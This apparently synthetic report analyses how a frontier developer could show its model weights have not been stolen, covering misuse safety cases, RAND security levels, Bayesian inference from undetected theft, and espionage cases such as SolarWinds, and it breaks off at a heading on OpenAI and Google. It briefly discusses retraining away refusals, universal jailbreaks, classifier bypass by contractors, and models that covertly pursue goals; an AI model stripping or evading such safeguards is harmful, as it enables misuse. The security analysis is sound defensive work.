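# Evidence that a frontier developer's model weights have not been stolen

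## Why a misuse safety case depends on the weights being secure

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are the companies that train the most capable models. They usually keep the weights on servers they control and sell access to the model over the internet. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model without the developer.

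Developers have begun to argue in writing that their models are safe from misuse, for instance by someone who wants help making a biological weapon. Most of that argument concerns misuse safeguards, such as refusal training, classifiers and account bans, which stop users from getting harmful help. These safeguards protect only the developer's own service, so the argument also depends on the premise, stated or assumed, that nobody outside the developer's control holds the weights. Evidence for or against this no-theft premise can come from monitoring of the developer's network, authorised break-in attempts, audits, and outside signs such as a copy offered for sale.

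### What a thief gets

Training a model repeatedly adjusts its weights using huge amounts of data. The resulting file runs to terabytes for frontier models. The research organisation RAND (2024) studied the theft of this file, rather than of source code or training data, because everything expensive about a model ends up in it. Reported training costs were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models of 2023. A thief avoids these costs and, according to RAND, needs only two other things. The first is computing power to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). The second is the architecture, which specifies how the weights are combined. Many employees know the architecture and could memorise it, and a thief might be able to work it out from the weights.

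Most safeguards against misuse would not apply to a stolen copy of the model, because they run on the developer's machines or in its dealings with customers. A typical set includes identity checks on customers, classifiers that screen each request and each answer, bans for repeat offenders, a bounty for people who report ways around the protections, and daily patches.

Refusal training is the exception, because it changes the weights themselves and is therefore copied with them, but a thief can soon remove it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than a hundred experts, notes that bad actors can disable such safeguards by retraining a model on harmful examples. It compares stolen weights to weights that a developer has deliberately published, except that the stolen model may be more capable and lack the precautions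 that accompany a planned release.

After a theft, the developer also cannot revoke access to the model. Anthropic could do so in a spring 2026 incident that involved its service rather than its weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get an API key, a credential that lets software call a model. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the classifiers that block biological requests. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes. If the contractors had held the weights, cancelling the key would not have stopped them. Someone who has the weights can store them offline, share exact copies and avoid any update from the developer. RAND counts one case, arguably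 two, in which a leading model leaked irreversibly.

### The claims in a misuse safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated level in a stated setting. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents one for a hypothetical developer whose AI assistant is capable enough to be dangerous without safeguards. Several of the researchers work at the UK government's AI Security Institute. Their top claim, C0, is that with safeguards the assistant adds no more than a threshold amount T of expected large-scale harm, which could be measured in, for example, deaths per year or financial damage. Three claims support C0.

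The summary version of C1 is that the assistant can pose the risks in question only by helping novices along one particular pathway, such as writing a computer virus. A novice is someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. The evidence for C1 is experts' interpretation of tests for dangerous capabilities in the model. The fuller version of C1 mentions only the pathway, but the definitions, the choice of testers and the risk estimate are still based on novices.

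C2 is conditional. If safeguards stay in place and the developer follows its policies, risk through that pathway stays below T. To support this, the developer pays a red team, people who try to get harmful requests past the safeguards, and records how long they take. Call E(r) the time spent on evasion to get r requests answered, and Q the number of such requests a novice would make per day with an unprotected model. Then the chances of success with and without safeguards are linked by

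p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

In words, a project that would have taken r/Q days now takes E(r) days longer to reach the same chance of success. The expected harm per year is

R = a · D · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the expected number of attempts in a year, D the damage per success, p(t) the chance that an attempt of length t succeeds, and f(t) the distribution of how long people are willing to keep trying. The developer then subtracts the harm expected if it had released no assistant at all. In this model safeguards do all their work through E(r). They make misuse slow enough that most people give up.

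C3 is the claim that the safeguards will stay in place, or improve, for as long as the deployment lasts. The evidence for it is the developer's own commitments and a judgement that no actor outside the developer seems "likely to be motivated and capable of removing safeguards." The outline contains no separate claim about weight security, which is understandable in an example about protections on an online service. But this means that only the judgement about outside actors supports the premise that no one steals the weights.

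### How a theft breaks the argument

Suppose a criminal group copies the weights three months into the deployment. The judgement behind C3 is now false, since an outsider with motive and ability has a version of the model without safeguards. C3 itself may still be literally true, because the classifiers on the developer's service are still running and the developer has kept every commitment. But the step from C2 and C3 to C0 fails, because C2 requires safeguards wherever the model runs, and C3 now covers only some of those places. Once the thief has trained the refusals out of the stolen copy, E(r) is zero for that copy. The equation then gives p_post = p_pre, so the thief's chance of success is what it would have been without safeguards.

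C1 fails for a different reason, which is that criminal groups and state intelligence services are not novices. The estimates of a, D and f(t) describe lone individuals with small budgets, so they can't be used to predict what an organisation with specialists and laboratories would do. Such a group might also use the model for something outside the single pathway that the developer analysed. If the thief instead posts the file on the internet and only novices use it, C1 could hold and only C3 would fail. Which claims fail therefore depends on what the thief does next, which the developer does not control.

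Theft also removes the developer's means of recovery. Clymer and colleagues simulate a sudden collapse of the safeguards, caused by a universal jailbreak, a trick that makes the model answer anything. In their example run, risk takes three months to climb past T. The developer has promised to correct dangerous deployments within one month, which leaves time to spare, and in the worst case it can restrict access to the assistant. After a theft, restricting access to its own service does not stop the stolen copy from running.

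Because C0 is about expected harm, the premise does not have to be certain. In an invented example, an unprotected model would add 10 units of expected harm a year, safeguards cut this to 1, and T is 2. If there is a one-in-five chance that a stolen copy is available all year, expected harm is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8, and the case fails. With these numbers, it fails if the chance of theft exceeds about 11%, however good the classifiers are. The true limit on the chance of theft would probably be lower, since the figure of 10 is still based on only novices using the copy.

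Other documents make the premise explicit. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024), which deals with models that might covertly pursue their own goals, has a separate heading for security against tampering and theft because a thief could redeploy the system without its control measures. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it paired its safeguards against jailbreaks with measures to protect the weights from non-state attackers. A later Anthropic risk report lists weight security, classifiers and a bug bounty among its mitigations for chemical and biological weapons.

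### Three propositions about theft

"The weights are secure" can mean at least three things, and people often run them together:

1. No theft has happened.
2. No theft will happen during the period that the safety case covers.
3. If a theft happened, the developer would notice in time to act.

Any of these can be true while another is false. If nobody has yet attacked a young company with poor security, its weights have not been stolen, but they are at high risk of theft. A company that rebuilt its defences in June may be very hard to rob from then on, but someone could already have copied the weights undetected in March. Good detection does not stop a thief who is quick or does not mind being noticed.

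The example safety case needs both the claim that the weights have not been stolen and the claim that they will not be. C3 covers the duration of the deployment, but a copy taken during training or internal testing does the same damage as one taken after release. The two claims need different evidence. Logs and forensic work are evidence about past theft, while a forecast has to rest on the strength of the defences and on who is likely to attack them.

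A developer that cannot promise to prevent theft can fall back on the claim that it would notice a theft in time, which could mean either before the copy is complete or before someone uses it to do harm. RAND points out that the size of frontier models makes copying easier to monitor or prevent, and a developer that spots a transfer halfway through may still be able to stop it. After the copy is complete, there may still be time before it is used. Clymer and colleagues assume that a novice needs at least two weeks of work to have any chance of causing large-scale harm, and many attempts would take months. An alarm in that interval has some value, but the remaining responses leave the copy intact and instead guard against its use. For example, governments could tighten the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. A developer that relies on noticing theft in its safety case has to specify which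 deadline it means and what it would do before then.

### Who might steal the weights, and how

Whether any of the three propositions is plausible depends on who the thief is. RAND's 2024 study, which drew on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, sorts attackers into five classes by resources and skill. It defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the class that each would probably stop. The levels are cumulative, so a developer at SL3 should also meet the requirements of SL1 and SL2.

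| Level | Adversary class it should stop | Examples of attackers | One measure at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyists; untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | Skilled individuals; capable groups making a low-priority attempt | Weights stored only on servers, never on staff devices |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups; disgruntled employees; industrial spies | Staff reach the weights only through software that limits copying |
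| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | State-sponsored groups; many intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | The handful of operations such a state cares about most | Weights stored on a completely isolated network |

The definitions are hedged. Systems at SL1 to SL4 can "likely thwart" their class of attacker, while an SL5 system is one that "could plausibly" be claimed to do so for most of that class's operations. In 2024, RAND judged that no one could achieve SL5. Its experts largely agreed on what the two lowest levels require, but their views on the highest levels ranged from believing that SL3 is enough against every attacker to believing that no defence is a real obstacle to the most capable states.

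The study also lists 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to the weights, in nine categories. They include ordinary software break-ins, bribing an employee, and stealing an extra copy of the weights from a forgotten, less protected server. According to RAND, such routes are often independent of each other, so heavy spending on one does not make up for a gap in another. Eight of the 38 are probably feasible only for attackers in the top two classes, so a company can defend itself well against criminals without ever having considered those eight.

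For each vector, the experts scored how likely a single operation by a given class of attacker was to succeed against an average technology company with only basic security. But a forecast has to allow for repeated attempts. If each of 50 independent attempts had a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 64%. According to RAND, the attackers that SL4 is meant to stop can mount their standard operations more than 100 times a year, though not all against one company.

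In distillation, one of the vectors, someone sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains another model on the answers. This does not count as theft as defined here, because nobody takes the weights. US agencies said in September 2026 that six China-based firms had distilled Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The resulting model has some of the original's abilities and, like a stolen copy, runs without the original developer's safeguards. Distillation is therefore a problem for a misuse safety case, even though the no-theft premise can be true while it goes on.

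### The public record

As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights. They pointed to other breaches at leading AI companies, including an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems.

The statement still appears to hold in early December 2026, but the evidence is weaker because it comes from press coverage since August rather than a survey of comparable breadth. None of the incidents in that coverage reached the weights. In September, researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI used Anthropic's Claude to break into OpenAI as part of security testing and reached private code, according to International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026). In the case of the contractors and Mythos Preview, The Next Web reports that nobody took weights or breached Anthropic's core networks. *OpenAI and Anthropic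 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Financial Times story that puts both companies at or just below SL3, though Anthropic disputes the basis for that assessment. The story describes theft by a state as a danger but reports no instance of it. Many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so the absence of reported thefts is weakest as evidence about well-resourced states, which SL3 is not built to stop.

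## What the absence of a detected theft shows

If a developer has found no sign of theft, that is some evidence that none occurred, but its strength depends on whether the developer would have noticed one. A company that keeps no logs will find no thefts whether or not any occurred. Veterinary scientists face the same problem in showing that a country is free of a cattle disease, since they can't test every animal and no test is perfect. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024), in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches...*, describe the task as "quantifying the evidence of absence from the absence of evidence." Their field has worked on this problem for four decades, and much of the reasoning also applies to stolen weights.

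### From silence to a probability

The calculation needs two numbers. The prior probability p is the chance, before anyone looks at the monitoring results, that a given kind of thief took the weights during the period in question. The detection probability d is the chance that the developer would have noticed such a theft by now. If there are no false alarms, three things can have happened:

- a theft that the developer noticed, with probability pd
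- a theft that it missed, with probability p(1 − d)
- no theft, with probability 1 − p

Silence rules out the noticed theft. The other two probabilities add up to 1 − pd, so

P(theft | silence) = p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

*Evaluation of temporal surveillance system sensitivity and freedom from bovine viral diarrhea*, a study of Danish dairy herds, rearranges the same formula to give the probability that there is no infection. The effect of finding no theft is easier to see in odds. The odds of theft are p/(1 − p) before the check, and finding none multiplies them by (1 − d). They fall to a tenth of their earlier value if monitoring would catch nine thefts in ten, and stay the same if it would catch none.

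Security teams constantly get false alarms. The formula can leave them out if someone investigates every alarm until it proves real or false. Disease surveys usually leave out false positives for the same reason, according to Meletis and colleagues. "Silence" then means that no alarm survived investigation, and a real theft that an analyst wrongly dismisses counts against d. Some alarms can't be settled, for example because the relevant logs no longer exist. Australia's polio surveillance has a separate category, "polio compatible," for patients whose samples were too late or too poor to settle the diagnosis. A developer with an unresolved alert is in a similar position. It has neither a confirmed theft nor silence, so the formula doesn't cover its case.

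Two invented examples show the range of results. Suppose a developer thinks there was a 5% chance that a crime syndicate would steal its weights this year, and a 0.9 chance that it would have noticed. It has noticed nothing. The chance that a syndicate has the weights is now 0.05 × 0.1 / (1 − 0.045), or about 0.5%. For a state intelligence service, the developer puts the chance of theft at 20% and its chance of noticing at only 0.3. The same silence then leaves 0.2 × 0.7 / (1 − 0.06), or about 15%. Other starting points give the following probabilities of theft after silence:

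| Chance of theft beforehand | d = 0.3 | d = 0.6 | d = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.6% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 14.9% | 9.1% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 41.2% | 28.6% | 9.1% |

To bring the state figure down to 1% through monitoring alone, the developer would need a d of about 0.96 for an intelligence service, which is higher than the example assumes for criminals. Nine alarm systems, each with an independent 30% chance of detecting the theft, would together reach about 0.96, but an intruder with an administrator's credentials might be able to switch off several of them at once.

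Better defences lower p, the prior probability of theft. If they halve the chance of state theft to 10%, the probability of an undetected theft, given that none has been detected, is about 7%. Raising d, the chance of detecting a theft, from 0.3 to about 0.7 would give the same result. The case should therefore not rest only on the absence of a detected theft. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises frontier AI safety cases for presenting a system as safe because the developer "cannot find issues with the system," whereas an aircraft engineer would point to decisions made throughout the design. Detecting no theft only lowers the estimate from its starting value, p, and a developer that can't explain how it protects the weights has no grounds for a low p.

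### The thefts that remain possible

In these examples, theft by the state service was four times as likely as theft by the syndicate before the developer checked its logs. The chance of a theft that happened and escaped notice is 0.2 × 0.7 = 14% for the state service and 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5% for the syndicate, so once the developer has checked and found nothing, theft by the state service is 28 times as likely. The ratio rises because the developer would detect a theft by the syndicate 90% of the time, but one by the state service only 30% of the time.

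Even if the state service had a starting chance of only 1%, making state theft the less likely kind, an unnoticed theft would still be more likely to be the state's (0.7% against 0.5%). This is because a skilled thief, who can use stolen staff credentials or copy the file slowly enough to blend in with normal traffic, is both more likely to succeed and less likely to set off an alarm.

A single detection rate for all thieves obscures this. If the two threats are independent and no theft has been detected, the chance that at least one of them has the weights is about 15.3%. If the developer improves its detection of criminals from 90% to 99%, it misses a tenth as many criminal thefts, but the overall chance falls only to 14.9%.

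Polio surveillance in Australia shows how strongly the conclusion drawn from the same absence of detected cases can depend on d, the probability of detection. Doctors there are supposed to report every case of sudden limp paralysis in children so that a laboratory can test for the virus. At most about 2% of infections cause this paralysis, so the virus could circulate for some time unnoticed. Watkins, Martin and colleagues (2009), in *An evaluation of the sensitivity of acute flaccid paralysis surveillance for poliovirus*, estimated that the system would have an 8.2% chance each month of detecting polio if one person in 100,000 were infected, and a 0.9% chance if one in a million were. Starting from even odds that the country was free of the virus, five years without a detected case raised that probability to 96.9% at the higher infection rate and 56.5% at the lower one.

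Theft of weights is probably closer to the less detectable case, since there may be only one event to notice and it needn't spread. Unlike a virus, a thief can also study the surveillance system to avoid it, which makes theft harder to detect in that respect.

### What a run of clean years adds

A developer might prefer to avoid guessing p and point to the industry's record instead. Suppose that each company-year is an independent trial with the same theft rate r. The chance that n of them pass without a theft is (1 − r)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on r is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%, which is

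r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 20 company-years, say four developers over five years, the limit is about 14%. So a clean record of that length is compatible with a theft every seven company-years or so. (It also doesn't mean that r is below 14% with 95% probability. A statement of that kind would need a prior again.)

The record limits the rate of discovered thefts to 13.9% a year. The same limit applies to all thefts only if every theft comes to light. If only 30% do, the limit for all thefts is 0.139/0.3, or about 46% a year. An outside observer knows only about thefts that are both discovered and made public. If companies notice 60% of thefts and half of those become public, the public record includes 30% of thefts. With that share, lowering the limit for all thefts to 1% a year would take almost 1,000 company-years without a publicly known theft, which a handful of frontier developers can't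 supply.

Company-years are not independent either. Developers may share cloud providers, contractors and open-source software, so one flaw can expose several of them in the same month, and a state that targets one may target them all. Twenty company-years might then contain no more information than five independent ones, for which the limit is 45% even if every theft comes to light. The years also differ from one another. A model from five years ago was worth much less to a thief than a current one, and both defences and attackers have changed since, so an average over the period could be very different from next year's risk.

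A check that found no theft also becomes weaker evidence over time, because a thief can arrive after it. Watkins and colleagues therefore discounted past results each month, at a rate based on the one known importation of polio in 30 years. Without the discount, the result for their more detectable case would have been roughly 99.4% instead of 96.9%. The effect grows quickly when new arrivals are more likely. In *Chlamydia pecorum prevalence in South Australian koala (Phascolarctos cinereus) populations*, 22 years of surveillance without a case gave a 96.5% probability that an island's koalas were free of the bacterium if the yearly chance of its introduction was 1%, but only 38.9% if that chance was 20%. Both figures assume that an infection would have reached 1% of the animals.

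Suppose that a state service has a 5% chance each year of stealing the weights, and that an undiscovered theft has a 30% chance of coming to light in that year and in each later one. If no theft is detected, the probability that the service has a copy levels off at about 12%. If a theft can come to light only in the year it happens, the probability keeps rising, to about 17% after five years without a detected theft and 30% after ten. In that case, each additional year leaves the developer less sure that nobody has ever taken a copy, though the older copies may matter less by then.

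### Where the two numbers could come from

To estimate p, a developer can start with attacks on comparable companies, intelligence about who is interested in its models, and expert estimates of how likely each kind of attack is to succeed. RAND's scores for single attacks can inform those success estimates, but they need adjusting for the developer's defences and the number of attempts, which outsiders mostly don't know.

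Disease surveillance programs usually estimate d with a scenario tree, which splits detection into steps and gives each step its own estimated probability. In the Australian study, detection required an infected child to develop paralysis, a doctor to report it, someone to collect two stool samples in time, and the laboratory to find the virus. The laboratory test was about 97% sensitive, but in New South Wales only about a fifth of reported cases had both samples collected on time, so the test's high sensitivity was of little use in most cases.

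A tree for theft might have three steps, in which the copying leaves a trace in the logs, a rule flags the trace, and an analyst recognises it as theft. If these steps have probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8, d is only about 0.5, even though each step is likely to succeed. Developers can measure some of these probabilities by staging attacks, and intrusions that outsiders discovered first give a rough idea of how often companies miss them. Each class of thief needs its own tree, and the one for leading intelligence services will have the least data behind it.

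In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried using a language model to estimate probabilities for safety cases. They had 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, play experts with different backgrounds. The copies gave probabilities in up to five rounds and saw a summary of everyone's answers after each. On 100 forecasting questions with known outcomes, the panel was better calibrated than the human forecasters on the website Metaculus. The researchers then asked the panel about defeaters, which are specific doubts that would undermine a step in a safety case if true. The panel gave a 69% probability to the doubt that serious cyberattacks may stay undisclosed, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points over ten runs.

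That small spread shows little more than that the procedure gives similar answers when repeated. The model gave seven of the eight doubts probabilities between 62% and 73%. This could mean that the doubts are about equally likely, or that the model gives about two thirds for most worries of this sort. The forecasting test doesn't show which is true, because it used questions whose answers anyone could look up later, and nobody can look up whether an undiscovered theft took place.

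The prior probability of theft (p) and the chance that a theft would be detected (d) are usually uncertain enough that they should be given as ranges. If p for a state intelligence service is between 5% and 30% and d is between 10% and 50%, the probability that it has stolen the weights if no theft has been detected ranges from under 3% to about 28%.

### The dispute over numerical confidence

Safety engineers have argued for years about whether figures like these should influence decisions to deploy a system. Barrett and colleagues used Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, to see how such figures would work for frontier AI. In this method, reviewers check the logic of a safety case, look for defeaters (reasons to doubt the case) and try to resolve them, and only then attach probabilities to the claims.

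Barrett and colleagues tested their method on a claim similar to the one behind a theft alarm, that a developer would detect a new type of AI-enabled cyberattack and take its model offline within seven days. The claim has seven parts, including three steps (monitoring, revising the safety case and shutting the model down) and the assumptions that support them. They used made-up probabilities of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8 for the three steps, allowed for some doubt about the assumptions, and multiplied to get 0.2 for the whole claim. A more cautious method, which adds up the doubts, gave zero. For 95% confidence in the claim, each of the seven parts would need about 99.3%. Barrett and colleagues expected this to be extremely difficult, and thought it quite likely that the doubt about monitoring would remain, since attackers work to avoid detection.

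The best-known objection to quantifying confidence in safety claims comes from NASA. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined 12 methods and found little evidence that any of them gives trustworthy results. They constructed examples in which nine of the methods gave implausible results. In one, a system has 21 hazards, and there is strong evidence that the developer has failed to remove one of them. The safety claim still scored 0.765 and was accepted. When they merged 19 of the other hazards into one, without changing the system or the evidence, the score fell to 0.079. A theft assessment could fail in the same way, giving a high score to a developer that watches twenty routes to the weights but leaves another open.

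Graydon and Holloway also pointed out that nobody has reliable data to feed into these methods, and that a figure can make a guess look more precise than it is. They concluded that there is "no plausible justification" for relying on such a method when deciding which critical systems to deploy, unless research provides strong, direct evidence that its results are trustworthy. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) repeats this conclusion for AI but omits the condition. Practitioners also seem to doubt numerical methods. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, 13 of whom had a negative view of these methods and one a positive view.

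Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, reply that most of the counterexamples arise because the methods in question apply arithmetic to arguments that are already unsound. In Assurance 2.0, reviewers would find the failed hazard while checking the logic and looking for defeaters, and would calculate nothing until someone had fixed it. Bloomfield and Rushby have also changed the arithmetic. For general use, they no longer recommend multiplying confidences or adding doubts, the two methods Barrett and colleagues applied, because both give very low figures for almost any large argument. The new version uses different formulas depending on how the supporting claims relate, for instance whether they cover separate problems or the same problem in different ways. The result is now meant only to help compare arguments and decide where more evidence is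 worth gathering, while logic and the search for defeaters remain the main tests.

This deals with the counterexamples fairly well, provided reviewers catch the bad claim beforehand. It does much less about the inputs, which still come from expert judgement. Bloomfield and Rushby don't offer the kind of direct evidence Graydon and Holloway asked for, such as an experiment showing that typical reviewers get accurate results.

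Newer methods for quantifying confidence still don't settle how strongly the absence of a detected theft counts as evidence. In *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026) propose splitting confidence into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, so that a claim with no evidence either way gets full uncertainty instead of a misleading 50%. That would help to separate "we looked and found nothing" from "we didn't look," but someone still has to decide how much belief is justified by a month of monitoring that detects no theft. In *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, Diemert and Weber (2026) estimate that three current methods would take 13 to 26 hours for an argument of about 350 parts, which looks manageable. However, they assume an average of five minutes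 to judge each piece of evidence, and it would take longer than that to work out how often a developer would notice theft by a foreign intelligence service.

The reply's distinction between probabilities inside an argument and confidence in the argument itself is useful for claims about theft. "No state service has our weights" would presumably fail the logic check if the best estimate of its being true were 85%. "The chance that a state service has our weights is below 20%" could pass, because the probability is part of the claim the developer has to justify. The formula for the chance of theft given silence likewise belongs inside the argument. Doubt about whether the developer has p and d right is separate, and it can matter more than the formula's result. In the crime syndicate example, suppose there is a one-in-five chance that the monitoring is broken and would notice nothing. The chance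 of theft after silence is then about 0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.4%, nearly three times the original figure.

The formula is more reliable for calculating how likely detection must be to support a developer's claim. To claim less than a 1% chance of state theft, a developer needs a detection probability, d, of about 0.96 if the prior probability of theft, p, is 20%, and about 0.91 if p is 10%. A reviewer can ask for evidence of detection at that level without relying on an exact estimate of p, and can reject the claim if there isn't any.

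## How often espionage goes undetected

Nobody knows what share of espionage goes undetected, because an operation enters the record only after someone discovers it. The discovered cases show how long the intruders had been inside, who noticed them, and how. In the espionage cases, discovery usually took months and often came from an outsider.

### Why copying is hard to notice

Someone who steals a file by copying it leaves the original in place and working, so the owner can learn of the theft only from traces of the copying or from what the thief does afterwards.

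The traces that espionage leaves can look like ordinary work. The intruders behind the SolarWinds break-ins of 2019 and 2020 created false credentials, impersonated legitimate users and got past multifactor authentication, according to testimony to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence. Employees can steal using their own accounts, so they don't need to impersonate anyone.

Traces of a break-in also disappear over time. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), a summary of the Google-owned incident-response firm's 2025 investigations, describes BRICKSTORM, a hidden program that lets an intruder return to a network at will. Intruders who used it had been inside for an average of 393 days, while companies commonly keep logs for 90. With those figures, a victim would have lost the records of roughly the first 300 days, including the break-in. Some activity is never logged, because BRICKSTORM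 runs in the memory of network appliances, which, as Kutscher (2026) explains in *M-Trends 2026*, have little storage and can't run standard security tools.

Intruders also clear logs and disguise when they changed files. Mandiant recommends sending logs to a separate system immediately and treating a sudden gap as an alarm. This helps only with devices that produce logs.

Spies also have good reason to stay quiet, because a victim who learns of espionage will cut off their access and assume that its secrets are out. A ransomware gang, by contrast, has to announce itself to get paid. A state that keeps quiet about stolen weights gives the developer no reason to look for the theft, and it might later use the same access to steal the next model.

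### What the break-in statistics measure

Dwell time is how long an intruder is in a network before being discovered. In Mandiant's 2025 cases the median was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Koreans who had taken remote IT jobs on false pretences. Espionage groups made up 16% of the groups Mandiant observed, up from 8%, so the overall median may have risen because the mix of cases changed, not because defenders got slower.

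Victims noticed the intrusion themselves in 52% of cases, an outsider told them in 34%, and the attackers told them in 14%. Ransomware distorts these figures because the gangs want their victims to know. Mandiant's separate breakdown for ransomware makes it possible to estimate the figures for other intrusions. Attackers told the victim in 44% of ransomware cases but in only 14% of all cases, so ransomware can be at most 0.14/0.44, or about 32%, of the total. The last column of the table shows the ranges that follow from this limit.

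| Who first told the victim or noticed | All cases | Ransomware | All other cases (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The victim's own staff or systems | 52% | 41% | 52–57% |
| An outsider | 34% | 15% | 34–43% |
| The attacker | 14% | 44% | 0–14% |

Outsiders therefore made between 34% and 43% of the discoveries that did not involve ransomware. Those cases still include ordinary data theft by criminals, so the share for espionage alone could be higher.

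All these figures cover only intrusions that someone eventually found, so they do not show how many went undetected. If 100 spying operations begin in a year, the median time to discovery could be 122 days whether victims discover 80 of them or only 20, with the same spread of delays. Better detection can even raise the median while leaving fewer spies hidden, because investigators who learn to recognise a program like BRICKSTORM find intrusions that began more than a year earlier.

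The median does set an upper limit on early detection. Half of the espionage cases that came to light took longer than 122 days, so the chance of discovery within 122 days was at most 50%, and only if every operation eventually came to light. If only half of all operations came to light, the chance was 25%. For a developer that starts with a 20% chance of state theft, as in the earlier example, four months without discovering a theft would lower that chance to 11% if the detection rate was 50%, or to 16% if it was 25%.

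If 40% of non-ransomware intrusions never came to light, the victims' own monitoring would have caught only about a third of all such intrusions, even if victims made 57% of the discoveries.

These numbers apply only roughly to weight theft. Mandiant sees the incidents it is called in to investigate, and a company that catches an intruder on the first day may never need its help, so its caseload would look worse than the average company's experience. An intrusion also does not necessarily mean that anything has been stolen. But a thief who copies the weights in the first week has succeeded even if the victim discovers the break-in on day eight.

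### SolarWinds

SolarWinds makes Orion, network management software that many US government agencies used. According to GAO (2022), the audit office of the US Congress, Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service had broken into the company as early as January 2019. The intruders changed Orion's source code just before it was compiled into a finished program. Customers then installed the altered version as a normal update from a trusted supplier.

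FireEye, a security company, discovered the breach about 22 months later, in November 2020. It had received an alert that one of its employees' accounts had registered a second phone for login codes. FireEye's chief executive, Kevin Mandia, told the House Committee on Homeland Security that such alerts are common when a popular new phone comes out. Staff followed it up anyway and found that someone had got around the company's two-factor login. More than 100 employees then investigated for weeks, almost around the clock, and traced the intrusion to a SolarWinds server. FireEye informed SolarWinds.

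The SolarWinds attackers spent several months inside the network of FireEye, a company whose business was finding intruders. Urgent Communications' *SolarWinds attackers lurked for ‘several months’ in FireEye’s network* quotes Mandia as saying they were active for only three hours one day, not at all for a week, and then for a couple of hours another day. Several federal agencies learned from Microsoft that they had been breached, according to GAO.

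The Record reports that Senator Mark Warner, then vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, believed the SolarWinds operation would still have been undetected if FireEye had not revealed it. The intrusions were missing from dwell-time statistics until November 2020. They might have stayed missing for much longer if an analyst had assumed that the second phone registered to an employee's account was a new handset.

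### The Microsoft signing key

A signing key is a short secret that a cloud company uses to mark login tokens as genuine. Anyone who has it can forge tokens and pass as a user. In its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of officials and private experts, examined the theft of a key that Microsoft had created in 2016. The thief was Storm-0558, a group with ties to the Chinese government. Because of a separate flaw in Microsoft's software, the key opened essentially any Exchange Online email account.

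The earliest known misuse was on 15 May 2023, but the Board heard that it may have begun earlier, because the date came from logs that Microsoft normally kept for 30 days. The group got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals, and took about 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone. Microsoft believed the group limited its targets to lower the risk of detection.

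The State Department noticed the activity on 15 June through a rule its security team had written, called "Big Yellow Taxi," which raised an alert when an unfamiliar application read someone's mail. The rule had given false alarms before, and the activity could have been normal, but analysts investigated and called Microsoft the next day. The rule was possible only because the department paid for a premium licence that included the relevant log. Few if any of the other victims had that licence. The Commerce Department heard from Microsoft a week later and couldn't examine its past activity, because Microsoft had never collected those records for customers without the licence.

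Microsoft at first assumed that the intruders had stolen passwords or infected devices. It didn't realise until 26 June that someone was forging tokens with its own key. It then drew up 46 hypotheses about how the intruders had obtained the key, ranging from theft by an insider when the key was created to the use of a secret quantum computer. In September 2023 it said that the intruders had probably taken the key from a file saved after a system crash. Microsoft soon realised that it had no evidence of such a file, but didn't correct the statement until March 2024.

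By the end of the Board's review, Microsoft still didn't know how or when the key had been stolen. It mainly suspected an earlier break-in, in which Storm-0558 had compromised the device of an engineer at Affirmed Networks, a company that Microsoft bought in 2020. Microsoft gave the engineer a corporate login without detecting the compromise, and the group used the login to move around Microsoft's network between April and August 2021. No specific evidence links that break-in to the key. The email theft went undetected for about a month, but the theft of the key could have gone undetected for up to seven years.

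The theft was discovered only because Storm-0558 had to use the key on Microsoft's own service, where a customer could see the results. A thief can run stolen weights on its own computers, where a rule like the State Department's would have nothing to detect.

### Intrusions at OpenAI and Google

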